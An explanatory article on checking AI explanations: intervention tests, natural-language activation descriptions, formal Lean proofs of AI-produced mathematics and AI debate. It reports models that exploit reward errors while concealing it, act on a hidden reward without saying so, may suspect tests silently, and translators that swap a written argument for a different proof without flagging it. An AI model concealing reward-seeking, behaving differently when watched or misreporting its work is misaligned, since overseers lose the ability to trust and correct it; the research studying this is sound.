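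Suppose a network adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The explanation is that it first calculates V = *x* + *y*, stores this at L, and then adds *z*. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. The explanation gives V = 9 from the source and *z* = 3 from the base, so the answer after the replacement should be 12. Other possibilities give other answers:

| What L really holds | The network's answer after the replacement |
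| --- | --- |
| x + y | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| x alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The final total | 15 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |

Before the replacement, all four networks answered 6. The choice of source also matters. With (4, 2, 6) as the source, a network that stores *x* + *y* and one that stores only *x* would both answer 9. Even with three single-digit numbers, there are a million pairs of inputs, so researchers usually test a sample and report how often the answers agree. As with factor A, a wrong explanation can score well if few of the tests would expose it.

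The location also has to be reasonably simple. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that, under mild assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they are allowed to define the location by an arbitrarily complicated transformation of the activations. Passing the test then provides no information about the network.

### Editing a translation

An NLA offers a cheaper way to intervene, because its reconstructor can turn an edited description into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the descriptions at the line break suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was already planning to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor,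 took the difference Δ between the two results, and added it to the real activation *h*:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

The number α sets the strength of the change. With a strong enough change, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and usually used "mouse" or "house" instead. The procedure worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

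Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the change might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had a plan. A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message) contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activation at the end of the code. This made odd answers more common than a random change of the same kind did, although the edit didn't tell the model to give an odd number.

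Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its situation. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading. The difference between the two reconstructions contains the content of the edit, so it might affect the model much as a new sentence in the prompt would. On this reading, the experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain kind of answer.

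The result supports only the weaker reading. A belief about rewards should affect more than one decision, such as whether the model looks for other ways to earn the reward, but the experiment measured only odd and even numbers. The behaviour also depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it in the public version of the model. Unlike an interchange intervention, this method adds numbers that the reconstructor has produced, which may put the model in a state that never occurs when it reads ordinary text.

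Šekrst and Geld nevertheless suggest using the method as a routine check. If editing a claim does not change the reconstruction, the claim should be flagged as unsupported. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the activation and see whether the model behaves as the edited claim implies.

### Finding a hidden aim

Researchers can also test explanations on a model they have trained to have a known hidden aim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the model that put chocolate in recipes, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained using a method by Samuel Marks and colleagues. The model was first trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 errors shared by all reward models. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these supposed errors and to conceal that it was doing so. For example,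 besides adding chocolate to recipes, it avoided advising people to see a doctor.

An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different sets of tools. To succeed, it had to find the common cause of the model's habits, which was that the model had learned that these habits exploited errors in reward models. Agents with an NLA could find this cause without seeing any of the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA descriptions linked this to "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoder features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not their cause, and did not reliably improve the success rate.

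NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data. They did not help agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, because those agents found the invented study almost immediately. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of habits agents discovered.

The result is less independent than it looks. The NLA's training did not include the invented documents, but its verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had been trained on them. The phrase about reward models could therefore have come from what the verbaliser had already learned, with the activation serving only as a cue. This matters if an investigator takes the description as evidence that the concept of reward models was active in the model while it wrote the recipe, but not if she only wants to know what the model has learned.

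A planted aim may also be easier to find than a natural one. Karvonen and colleagues note that narrow training often leaves a concept in the activations that is unrelated to the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. An ordinary feature of the prompt usually caused the behaviour that their own system found, and nothing looked out of place.

### Does the model suspect a test?

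Developers want to know whether a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. They can't observe the suspicion directly, and nobody has planted it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to affect it. They counted a response from Claude Opus 4.6 as showing suspicion if any of its 50 sampled NLA descriptions mentioned an evaluation.

The researchers first compared tests with real use. More than 5% of responses counted as suspicious in 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected anything. In a sample of 50 real programming sessions, two counted as suspicious, and both were conversations about designing tests. The researchers then pushed the model's activations towards or away from those produced by a statement that it was being tested, and this measure of suspicion rose or fell accordingly. Finally, they rewrote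 the prompts of 11 tests to sound more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same in all 11, though some of the falls were small enough to be chance.

So the measure moves in the right direction, but its absolute level means little. Suppose each description has a 1% chance of mentioning an evaluation by mistake, independently of the others. A response with 50 descriptions then has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of counting as suspicious, while a response with ten has a 10% chance. A figure of 20% therefore does not mean that the model suspected a test a fifth of the time, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

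Šekrst and Geld object that a state that tracked artificial-sounding prompts, or the usual format of a test, would respond to the three changes in the same way. Their objection is convincing for the comparison with real use and for the rewritten prompts. It is less convincing for the second experiment, because the researchers derived that change from a statement about testing, not from the style of a prompt. Even so, the second experiment cannot distinguish a model that believes it is being tested from one that merely represents the topic of testing.

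### Turning an explanation into a proof

All of these tests use samples, so a wrong explanation can pass if the sample misses the cases where it fails. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a model over every possible input.

Researchers trained 151 small networks to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all and find a network's exact accuracy. This counts as a proof, but it is very long and requires no understanding of the network. The researchers also worked out how the networks do the task. A network gives each number a weight, which grows about 3.4 times for each increase of one, and then copies the number with the most weight.

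This explanation shortens the proof because a single calculation can cover many inputs. For instance, if the order of the numbers hardly matters, the proof need not check each order separately. But the explanation is never exactly right, and the proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. Suppose the explained part of a network puts the right answer 10 points ahead of the others. If the unexplained part can shift the scores by at most 4 points, the answer is certainly right. If it might shift them by 12, the proof has to count the answer as wrong, even if the real shift is only 1. A more accurate explanation leaves less unexplained, so the proof can guarantee a higher accuracy.

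| How much of the explanation the proof uses | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (try every input) | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Part | 34 million | 95% |
| All, in one of the best short proofs | 2 million | 70% |

The guarantee falls because the shorter proofs rely more on an imperfect explanation. Among proofs of the same kind and length, networks that matched the explanation more closely had higher guarantees.

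The program that calculates the guaranteed accuracy has to give a valid result whatever explanation it receives, so a bad explanation can only make the guarantee low or the calculation long. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used this property to settle a disagreement between two teams, who had given different explanations of networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. Neither explanation led to a useful guarantee. Wu and Jaburi's team found a structure that both had missed, and for rearrangements of five objects their new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The calculation was three times faster than trying every input.

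No one has done this for a whole language model. There are too many inputs to try them all, and small errors in the explanation can grow from layer to layer. If each layer can at most double the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own, the largest possible error is 0.15 after four layers and more than 10,000 after twenty. In practice most errors probably cancel out, but a proof can use that fact only if we can explain why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation.

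People also had to write the early proofs by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers many layers at once. The method gives meaningful bounds for single layers of a small model that writes children's stories, but for the full model the possible error is too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

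Other researchers prove less about larger models. *BlockCert* (2025) gives an error bound for a simplified copy of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and proves the bound's underlying theorem in Lean. The bound depends on measurements from sample inputs and on an assumption about how much each layer can magnify an error, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for all inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a finding about one input also holds for all sufficiently similar inputs.

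Another option is to give up proof and estimate how errors typically combine. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate a network's average output from its weights without running it on any inputs. For networks with four hidden layers, their best methods were in some cases over 100 times as efficient as averaging over random inputs, and the advantage was greater for rare events, which a sample is likely to miss. But these networks had random weights, so they had learned nothing that needed explaining. The approach also requires an exact mathematical description of the possible inputs and of what counts as an error, which exists for a board game but not for a conversation.

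## Does a machine-checked proof vouch for its written explanation?

A theorem can be stated exactly, so Lean can guarantee that it holds in every case. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement in the code. A reader still needs to know whether that statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem, and whether the accompanying prose describes the same argument as the code.

People have checked the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis very thoroughly. For another famous problem, about fluid flow, a team compared the code with the written proof and found that the arguments differed.

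### Is it the right theorem?

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that a translator can turn "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into "there are infinitely many prime numbers" and still produce code that compiles. The people who checked the Riemann proof therefore had to check its statement too. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified both on November 21, the day after the release. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, they checked how the problem was formulated, whether the code compiled, whether the proved theorem matched the expected one, and whether the proof was valid.

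Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The statement is roughly that for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The hypothesis has always excluded the negative even integers. The formal version also excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Mathlib assigns it an artificial one, since functions in Lean must have a value everywhere.

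A number theorist can check that line in a minute, but she also has to trust the definition of ζ, which depends on many other definitions. One reason to trust it is that people have used it. Loeffler and Stoll's project also includes a proof of a classical theorem of Dirichlet, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. A badly wrong definition would probably have interfered with that proof. They also published their work more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have chosen the definition to make Alpöge's proof easier.

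Two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the statement in Mathlib and not an easier one, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that the tools matched all five main theorems. These include a generalised Riemann hypothesis for the family of Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every function mathematicians would like to extend it to. Someone who knows only that Alpöge proved "the generalised hypothesis" could easily assume that the code proves more than it does.

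An author can also cheat by assuming what needs proving. Lean lets people add axioms, so a file that added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could prove it in one line. A simple command reveals such cheating by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. For Alpöge's theorems, it lists only Mathlib's three standard axioms, which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* names as propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound. Roughly, they let mathematicians treat equivalent statements as equal, pick an element from any nonempty collection, and treat objects as equal when they differ only in ways mathematicians have chosen to ignore.

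That leaves the possibility of a bug in the checker. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the proof through several checkers written independently of Lean's kernel. HeadTopics reports that two of them, nanoda and con-leche, accepted it. A third, lean4lean, accepted every file, although Sutherland had to raise the step limit for five of them. According to Mint, con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checkers also worked on an export that could not run code, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

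It is hard to think of a mistake in the theorem that would survive these checks, but they apply only to the code, not to the guides that Rubinstein and others wrote.

### A paper that few could read

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down after a finite time (called *blow-up*). On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up can happen.

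OpenAI had started a week earlier, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the problems. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, at a cost of perhaps $6 million to $10 million, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*. The company released a dense 166-page paper with Lean code, which it described as a formalisation of the paper's results.

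Specialists already knew the general approach, which the European Mathematical Society (2026) described as close to a strategy suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. Even so, mathematicians struggled with the paper. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, called it "a terribly written paper". Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine, though he thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting.

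Few of them thought the proof was wrong, because the Lean code had compiled. That is a good reason to believe the theorem, but it supports the paper's argument only if the code contains the same argument.

### Where the prose and the code part ways

Bastounis and colleagues begin with an example small enough to check by hand. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a wrong proof of it, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and adds that neither factor is negative. Both claims fail at x = 0, where p(x) is 1 but the supposed factorisation gives −1, and where x − 1 is negative. They then asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model, to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles.

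The model produced a correct proof using the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1, so the theorem holds. Lean accepted the proof, but this did not confirm the written argument, in which every important step was false.

A translator can also replace a correct argument with a different one. Bastounis and colleagues gave the model a theorem about symmetric tables of numbers, in which the entry in row 1, column 2 equals the one in row 2, column 1, and so on. The theorem says that if you multiply such a table by itself, the sum of the diagonal entries of the result is never negative. The written proof changed coordinates so that every entry off the diagonal became zero, then added up the squares of the diagonal entries. The Lean proof skipped the change of coordinates and added up the squares of all the original entries.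 For the table with rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), the written route gives (2 + √5)² + (2 − √5)² = 18 and the Lean route gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 18. Both are valid, but a student could not use the Lean proof to check whether she had used the change of coordinates correctly.

They found the same thing in OpenAI's proof. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns a function *F* that repeats in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern. The proof has to reverse a derivative taken in a fixed direction, and the lemma limits how rough the result can be. The paper controls the result's derivatives up to order *m* using the derivatives of *F* up to order *m* + 4, but the closest theorem in the code needs the derivatives of *F* up to order *m* + 5.

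Both numbers come from splitting *F* into waves. Each extra derivative of *F* that the proof can use makes the contribution of a wave with frequency *r* smaller by a factor of about *r*. Reversing the operation can make it larger by about the same factor, so with four extra derivatives the contribution shrinks like 1/r³. The number of waves with frequency near *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so together they contribute about 1/r², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite. The Lean proof relies on an auxiliary theorem in which each contribution shrinks like 1/r⁴, so it needs a fifth derivative.

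The paper's count of four therefore looks right, and the code uses a looser estimate. This does not affect the main theorem, since *F* has derivatives of every order. But Lean has not checked the paper's sharper bound, so a mathematician who applied it to a less smooth function would be relying on the prose alone.

In the other case they examined closely, the reasoning changes as well. The paper has to show that two solutions of a constructed problem are the same. One step limits an effect of the pressure within a distance of roughly *R*. Let *B* measure how large the difference between the two solutions' velocities is in that region, let *A* measure how sharply the difference varies, and let *C* be a constant that doesn't depend on *R*. The two limits are:

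- Paper: (C/R) · [(B + 1) · B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) · B^(3/4)]
- Code: C · [(B^(1/2) + 1) · (A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) · B^(3/4)]

The final terms are equal because 1/R times R^(−3/4) is R^(−7/4). The rest differs, and only the limit in the code involves *A*. The paper also has an inequality that limits *B* in terms of *A*, but it cannot remove *A* from the code's limit.

*A* appears because the Lean proof uses a different argument from the paper's. The paper cites a published theorem about the operators that connect pressure with velocity. The Lean proof uses only a simpler case of that theorem, but it then has to bound the size of a function by its rate of change. Bastounis and colleagues do not explain why the model did this. One possible reason is that a paper can cite a theorem without proving it, whereas in Lean somebody has to prove it too. The version in the code is stronger in one respect,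 since it holds at every moment and the paper's holds only at almost every moment.

### Two proofs of one theorem

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thinks the code solves the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, OpenAI confirmed the mismatch and said that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

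That answer is reasonable if the only question is whether the theorem is true, but it doesn't help someone trying to learn from the proof. If there are two proofs, Lean has checked only the formal one, which almost nobody can read. The one written for people still needs ordinary peer review. Some of the paper's lemmas may match the code exactly, but a reader can't tell which without comparing the two.

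Comparing a proof with its written explanation is slow. Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking. GPT-6 Astra described each of the two mismatches in under four minutes, but the researchers had already told it which lemma or bound to examine and that they suspected a mistranslation.

In October 2026 OpenAI released another 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If each manuscript took two weeks, one team would need almost 28 years to compare them all with their code, although most are probably easier than the Navier–Stokes paper. Kevin Buzzard told the October meeting at the Royal Society that the AI laboratories were doing only one part of the job.

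### Why the argument changes

Researchers call the translation of ordinary mathematical writing into a language such as Lean *autoformalisation*. Bastounis and colleagues describe the usual way of doing it for a proof as a loop:

1. The AI system receives a correct formal statement of the theorem and a written proof.
2. It writes a Lean proof, using the written one as a guide.
3. If Lean rejects the result, the system revises it and tries again.
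4. It stops as soon as Lean accepts a proof.

The loop ends when the system finds any valid proof of the theorem, and nothing in it rewards keeping the original reasoning. If the written proof contains a real mistake, a faithful translation can't pass, so the system can finish only by finding a different proof.

Mathematicians had hoped that a loop like this would protect them from AI's mistakes. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Buzzard imagined an AI correcting the errors that Lean flagged, and Terence Tao thought that requiring formal proofs would "in principle" solve most of the problem of convincing but wrong arguments. Formal proofs do solve most of that problem for the theorem. But Tao also warned in the same article that AI systems "will cheat like crazy" to achieve a given goal. Here the goal is code that compiles, and a system can achieve it without cheating while ignoring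 the text it is supposed to translate.

### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about faithful translation in general. They imagine a textbook whose author writes down a polynomial *p* with whole-number coefficients. The author defines *n* as the smallest of the numbers 0, 1, 2, … for which the equation

p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in which x₁ to x_k are also numbers of this kind. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

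The algebra is trivial, but *r* exists only if *n* does. If the polynomial is 2x₁ − n, the equation has a solution for n = 0 but none for n = 1, so *n* is 1 and *r* is 1/2. If the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution, so no number fits the definition of *n* and *r* does not exist.

A translator can still get Lean to accept the second version. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of such numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The code therefore takes *n* to be 0 and *r* to be 1, and (1 + 1)² equals 1 + 2 + 1. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis avoids this problem by excluding the point where zeta has an artificial value.

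Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must refuse the passage when *r* does not exist. This requires determining whether *r* exists, which no program can always do. The argument builds on the *halting problem*, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. Work that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970 showed that deciding whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution is just as hard.

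Suppose someone had a magic device that solved the halting problem. She could use it to test *n* = 0, *n* = 1 and so on. If the equation had no solution for some *n*, she would eventually find it. But if it had a solution for every *n*, she would test for ever without learning that *r* doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no method can always settle the question, even with the device, once the polynomials have nine or more unknowns besides *n*. More complicated definitions make the problem harder still, through an endless series of levels. This is what they mean when they call faithful autoformalisation "harder than any computational problem".

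This worst-case result rules out a translator that gives a definite and correct answer for every possible text. It leaves open a translator that handles every text mathematicians have actually written, or one that sometimes answers "unknown". Similarly, the undecidability of the halting problem doesn't stop programmers from proving that particular programs halt.

Mathematicians also normally prove that a number exists before they use it. When an author has not done so, the translator could write the existence of *n* into the code as an explicit assumption instead of deciding whether *n* exists. Bastounis and colleagues would presumably object that this adds something to the text, but it seems a fair translation when the author took the existence of *n* for granted.

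The theorem also doesn't explain what went wrong with Navier–Stokes. Choosing between four derivatives and five doesn't require solving an unsolvable problem, and the loop explains that mismatch well enough. The theorem gives us more reason to doubt promises of a perfect translator than to doubt that a good one can be built.

### Translating the proof back

An obvious remedy is to translate the Lean proof back into prose and compare the result with the original prose. In the polynomial example, this would probably expose the error at once, because the new text would contain (x − 1)²(x + 1) where the original has (x − 1)(x + 1)².

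Bastounis and colleagues point out that *back-translation* has the same problem in reverse. Someone has to confirm that the new prose is faithful to the Lean proof and that its reasoning matches the original's, and Lean can check neither. Mistakes can also cancel out. If "odd" becomes "prime" on the way into Lean and "prime" becomes "odd" on the way back, the two texts will agree. A model that has seen the original paper might also repeat its wording instead of describing the code.

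OpenAI could have published a back-translation of the Lean proof instead of its paper. Readers would then at least have had an account of the proof that Lean checked, but they would still have needed a way to check whether the account was faithful.

### How often do statements change their meaning?

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI systems translate a theorem's statement into code that compiles but means something else. The researchers took 227 statements from university textbooks on algebra, topology and analysis. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded each translation that compiled, and the researchers accepted it only if both gave it at least 9 out of 10. In a test on 59 translations by a separate system, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 54 times.

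The system they studied most closely was an agent based on GPT-5.2, which could search Mathlib and try out its code in Lean. Human reviewers looked at every translation that compiled but that the judges rejected:

| Result for the agent | Statements |
| --- | --- |
| Did not compile | 29 |
| Compiled, and both judges accepted it | 131 |
| Compiled, but judges and human reviewers rejected it | 54 |
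| Compiled, and human reviewers overruled the judges' rejection | 13 |

A separate check found that about 4% of accepted translations were wrong. Together, these figures suggest that about 60 of the 198 statements that compiled (30%) did not mean what the textbook meant. Typical errors in such translations are a missing condition, a changed domain, or a conclusion that is too strong or too weak.

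Feedback from Lean was part of the problem. It produced most of the agent's improvement in writing statements that compiled, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the test of meaning. An agent revising its work in response to this feedback can therefore change the theorem as well as its proof, unless someone has settled the formal statement beforehand.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and the same share of those by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own when it worked without tools. In 454 attempts, the two newer models produced 54 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 rejected. A closer review classified only four of these as real errors. However, one of the two reviewers was Claude Opus 5.5, which had also produced some of the translations. The other was GPT-6.1 Sol. The count also excludes any errors that GPT-5.2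 accepted. Zhang and colleagues had compared this kind of review with human labels, but those labels came from the older agent's mistakes, which may be easier to recognise.

Whole books are harder to translate than separate statements, because an error in a definition affects everything that depends on it. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote reactions from the Lean community's forum. Jack McCarthy looked at one book, for which Meta had reported success on 56% of the target statements, and could not find a single statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the project's successes in algebraic geometry were exactly the results that Mathlib already contained. Meta had mainly used other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful.

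Some tests of meaning rely on Lean instead of a judge's opinion. If a person has already approved one formal statement, a program can try to prove that it implies a new statement and that the new statement implies it. In strict logic, any two true theorems imply each other, so the version that Zhang and colleagues used requires each proof to use the statement it starts from. For example, if there are infinitely many primes, it follows easily that there are infinitely many odd numbers, since 2 is the only even prime. The opposite direction would need a whole new proof that there are infinitely many primes, one that makes no real use of the odd numbers.

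Passing the test is strong evidence that two statements agree, but failing it is weak evidence that they differ. Zhang and colleagues applied the test to 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted, and 113 passed. The other 70 failed only because the program did not find the proofs.

### Does the translator follow the proof?

Confirming that a theorem's statement is correct does not check the written argument for it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026) tests whether translators follow a written proof by making 2,637 edits to existing proofs, such as altering a number, reversing a symbol, or deleting the reason for a step. For example, if a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, the edited version might have 2x = 16. A faithful translator copies the 16 into Lean, where the proof fails as it should, while an unfaithful one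 restores the 14 without flagging the change.

The seven systems the researchers tested mostly restored the original. When the researchers deleted the reason for a step, the systems often filled it in, whereas a faithful translation would have left a visible gap. Filling gaps would be helpful in an assistant meant to find proofs, but in a translator meant to check them, it hides the mistakes that the check should reveal.

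Most of the systems were small, and four of them were built to find proofs rather than translate them, so the result may overstate the problem for the best current models. But the polynomial example shows that GPT-6 Astra can also produce an unfaithful translation. Its users had asked for a proof that compiles, and a faithful translation of their argument could not have compiled.

Other researchers try to preserve the argument by dividing it into pieces. The system in *ProofFlow* (2025) turns each step of a written proof into a separate lemma and records which earlier steps it depends on, so the Lean version has to follow the original reasoning. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) divides proofs from Euclid's *Elements* into segments and formalises them one at a time. If a segment fails, the reader knows which part of the prose to examine. But Euclid's proofs are short and orderly,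 and a 166-page paper that skips routine steps would be much harder to divide.

Smaller pieces are also easier to compare. *FaithSieve* (2026) scores each Lean statement against the step it should represent, checking, for example, whether the objects are the same, whether an implication runs in the right direction, and whether an assumption has become a conclusion. A statement passes only if its total and every critical score are high enough, so a reversed implication fails it even when the other scores are high. But the scores come from a language model, which could misread the same step the translator misread.

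## Can rival AI explainers expose each other's errors?

Comparing the Navier–Stokes paper with its code took two weeks because a mismatch could have been anywhere. A reader would have much less to do if another AI system, rewarded for finding errors, flagged one line as wrong. She would then need to judge only that line.

### A million steps in twenty rounds

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, explain the same calculation, in which each of a million steps changes a running total. They agree on the starting total and the rules, but Alice's result is 7,312 and Bob's is 7,302. The reader can't repeat a million steps, so she asks both for the total after step 500,000. If their totals differ, the disagreement began in the first half; otherwise, it began in the second. She then asks about the middle of that half, and so on.

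Each round halves the number of steps in dispute. Since 2^20 is just over a million, twenty rounds are enough to narrow a million steps down to one. Alice and Bob agree that the total before this step was 4,127 and that the step adds 385, but Alice gets 4,512 and Bob gets 4,502. The reader does one addition and finds that Bob is wrong.

She still hasn't checked the rest of Alice's account. If both systems had made the same mistake at step 200, their totals would have matched there and the search would have missed it. The method finds the right answer only if at least one system gives it.

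According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the reader can manage with even less. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. If the calculation consists of *s* simple operations on yes-or-no values, the reader needs at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which give the disputed operation's location, its two inputs and its claimed result. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits.

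### Debate as a game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game in which two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

In theory, a second debater greatly increases what a judge with limited time can settle. A judge who checks a single written argument can settle problems in the class NP, where every "yes" answer has a reasonably short proof. With two perfect debaters, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

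Take the claim that White can force a win in some board game within 60 moves. A full proof would need an answer to every possible series of moves by Black. But if one debater plays White and the other plays Black, the judge only has to look at the final position. If both debaters play perfectly, White wins within 60 moves if and only if the claim is true.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two agents competed to convince a program that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, the debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

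### Errors that neither side can find

In the running-total example, Bob could work out every intermediate total himself. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described what can go wrong when the honest side can't do this. They called it the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a debater can win with a false claim. Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is actually the product of two primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of her claims is false. To find out which one, he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If he challenges a range at random each time, Alice keeps dividing it, and he almost certainly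 ends up at a number that isn't a factor, so Alice wins.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proposes one solution, which requires the debater to write out the complete argument in a form that people could check. But readers of the Riemann proof need help because they lack such a complete and reliable account.

Prover-estimator debate doesn't require the whole argument. It works as follows:

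1. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question and divides her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

In each round, Alice earns points if Bob's probability for a claim doesn't fit his probabilities for its parts and she has correctly said whether it is too high or too low. In the last round, the person's judgement replaces Bob's probabilities for the parts.

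Bob no longer has to find the false subclaim. If Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges, he can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably choose a range without a factor, where Bob is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she then divides that range into ten, he will be wrong by at most 1 point, so she gains very little from her false argument.

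An honest Alice can win if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of changing, where ρ is fairly small.

For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, a single error overturns the majority and ρ is 50. ρ is also 50 for an argument with 50 steps that all have to be right, as the steps of most mathematical proofs do. The method is therefore better suited to a medical claim with plenty of evidence than to a long proof.

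The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true. Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without any assumption about stability, but he needs more computation than she does. The paper's limit on his computation includes a factor of *q* · 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is 128 for two subclaims and over 10 billion for ten. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

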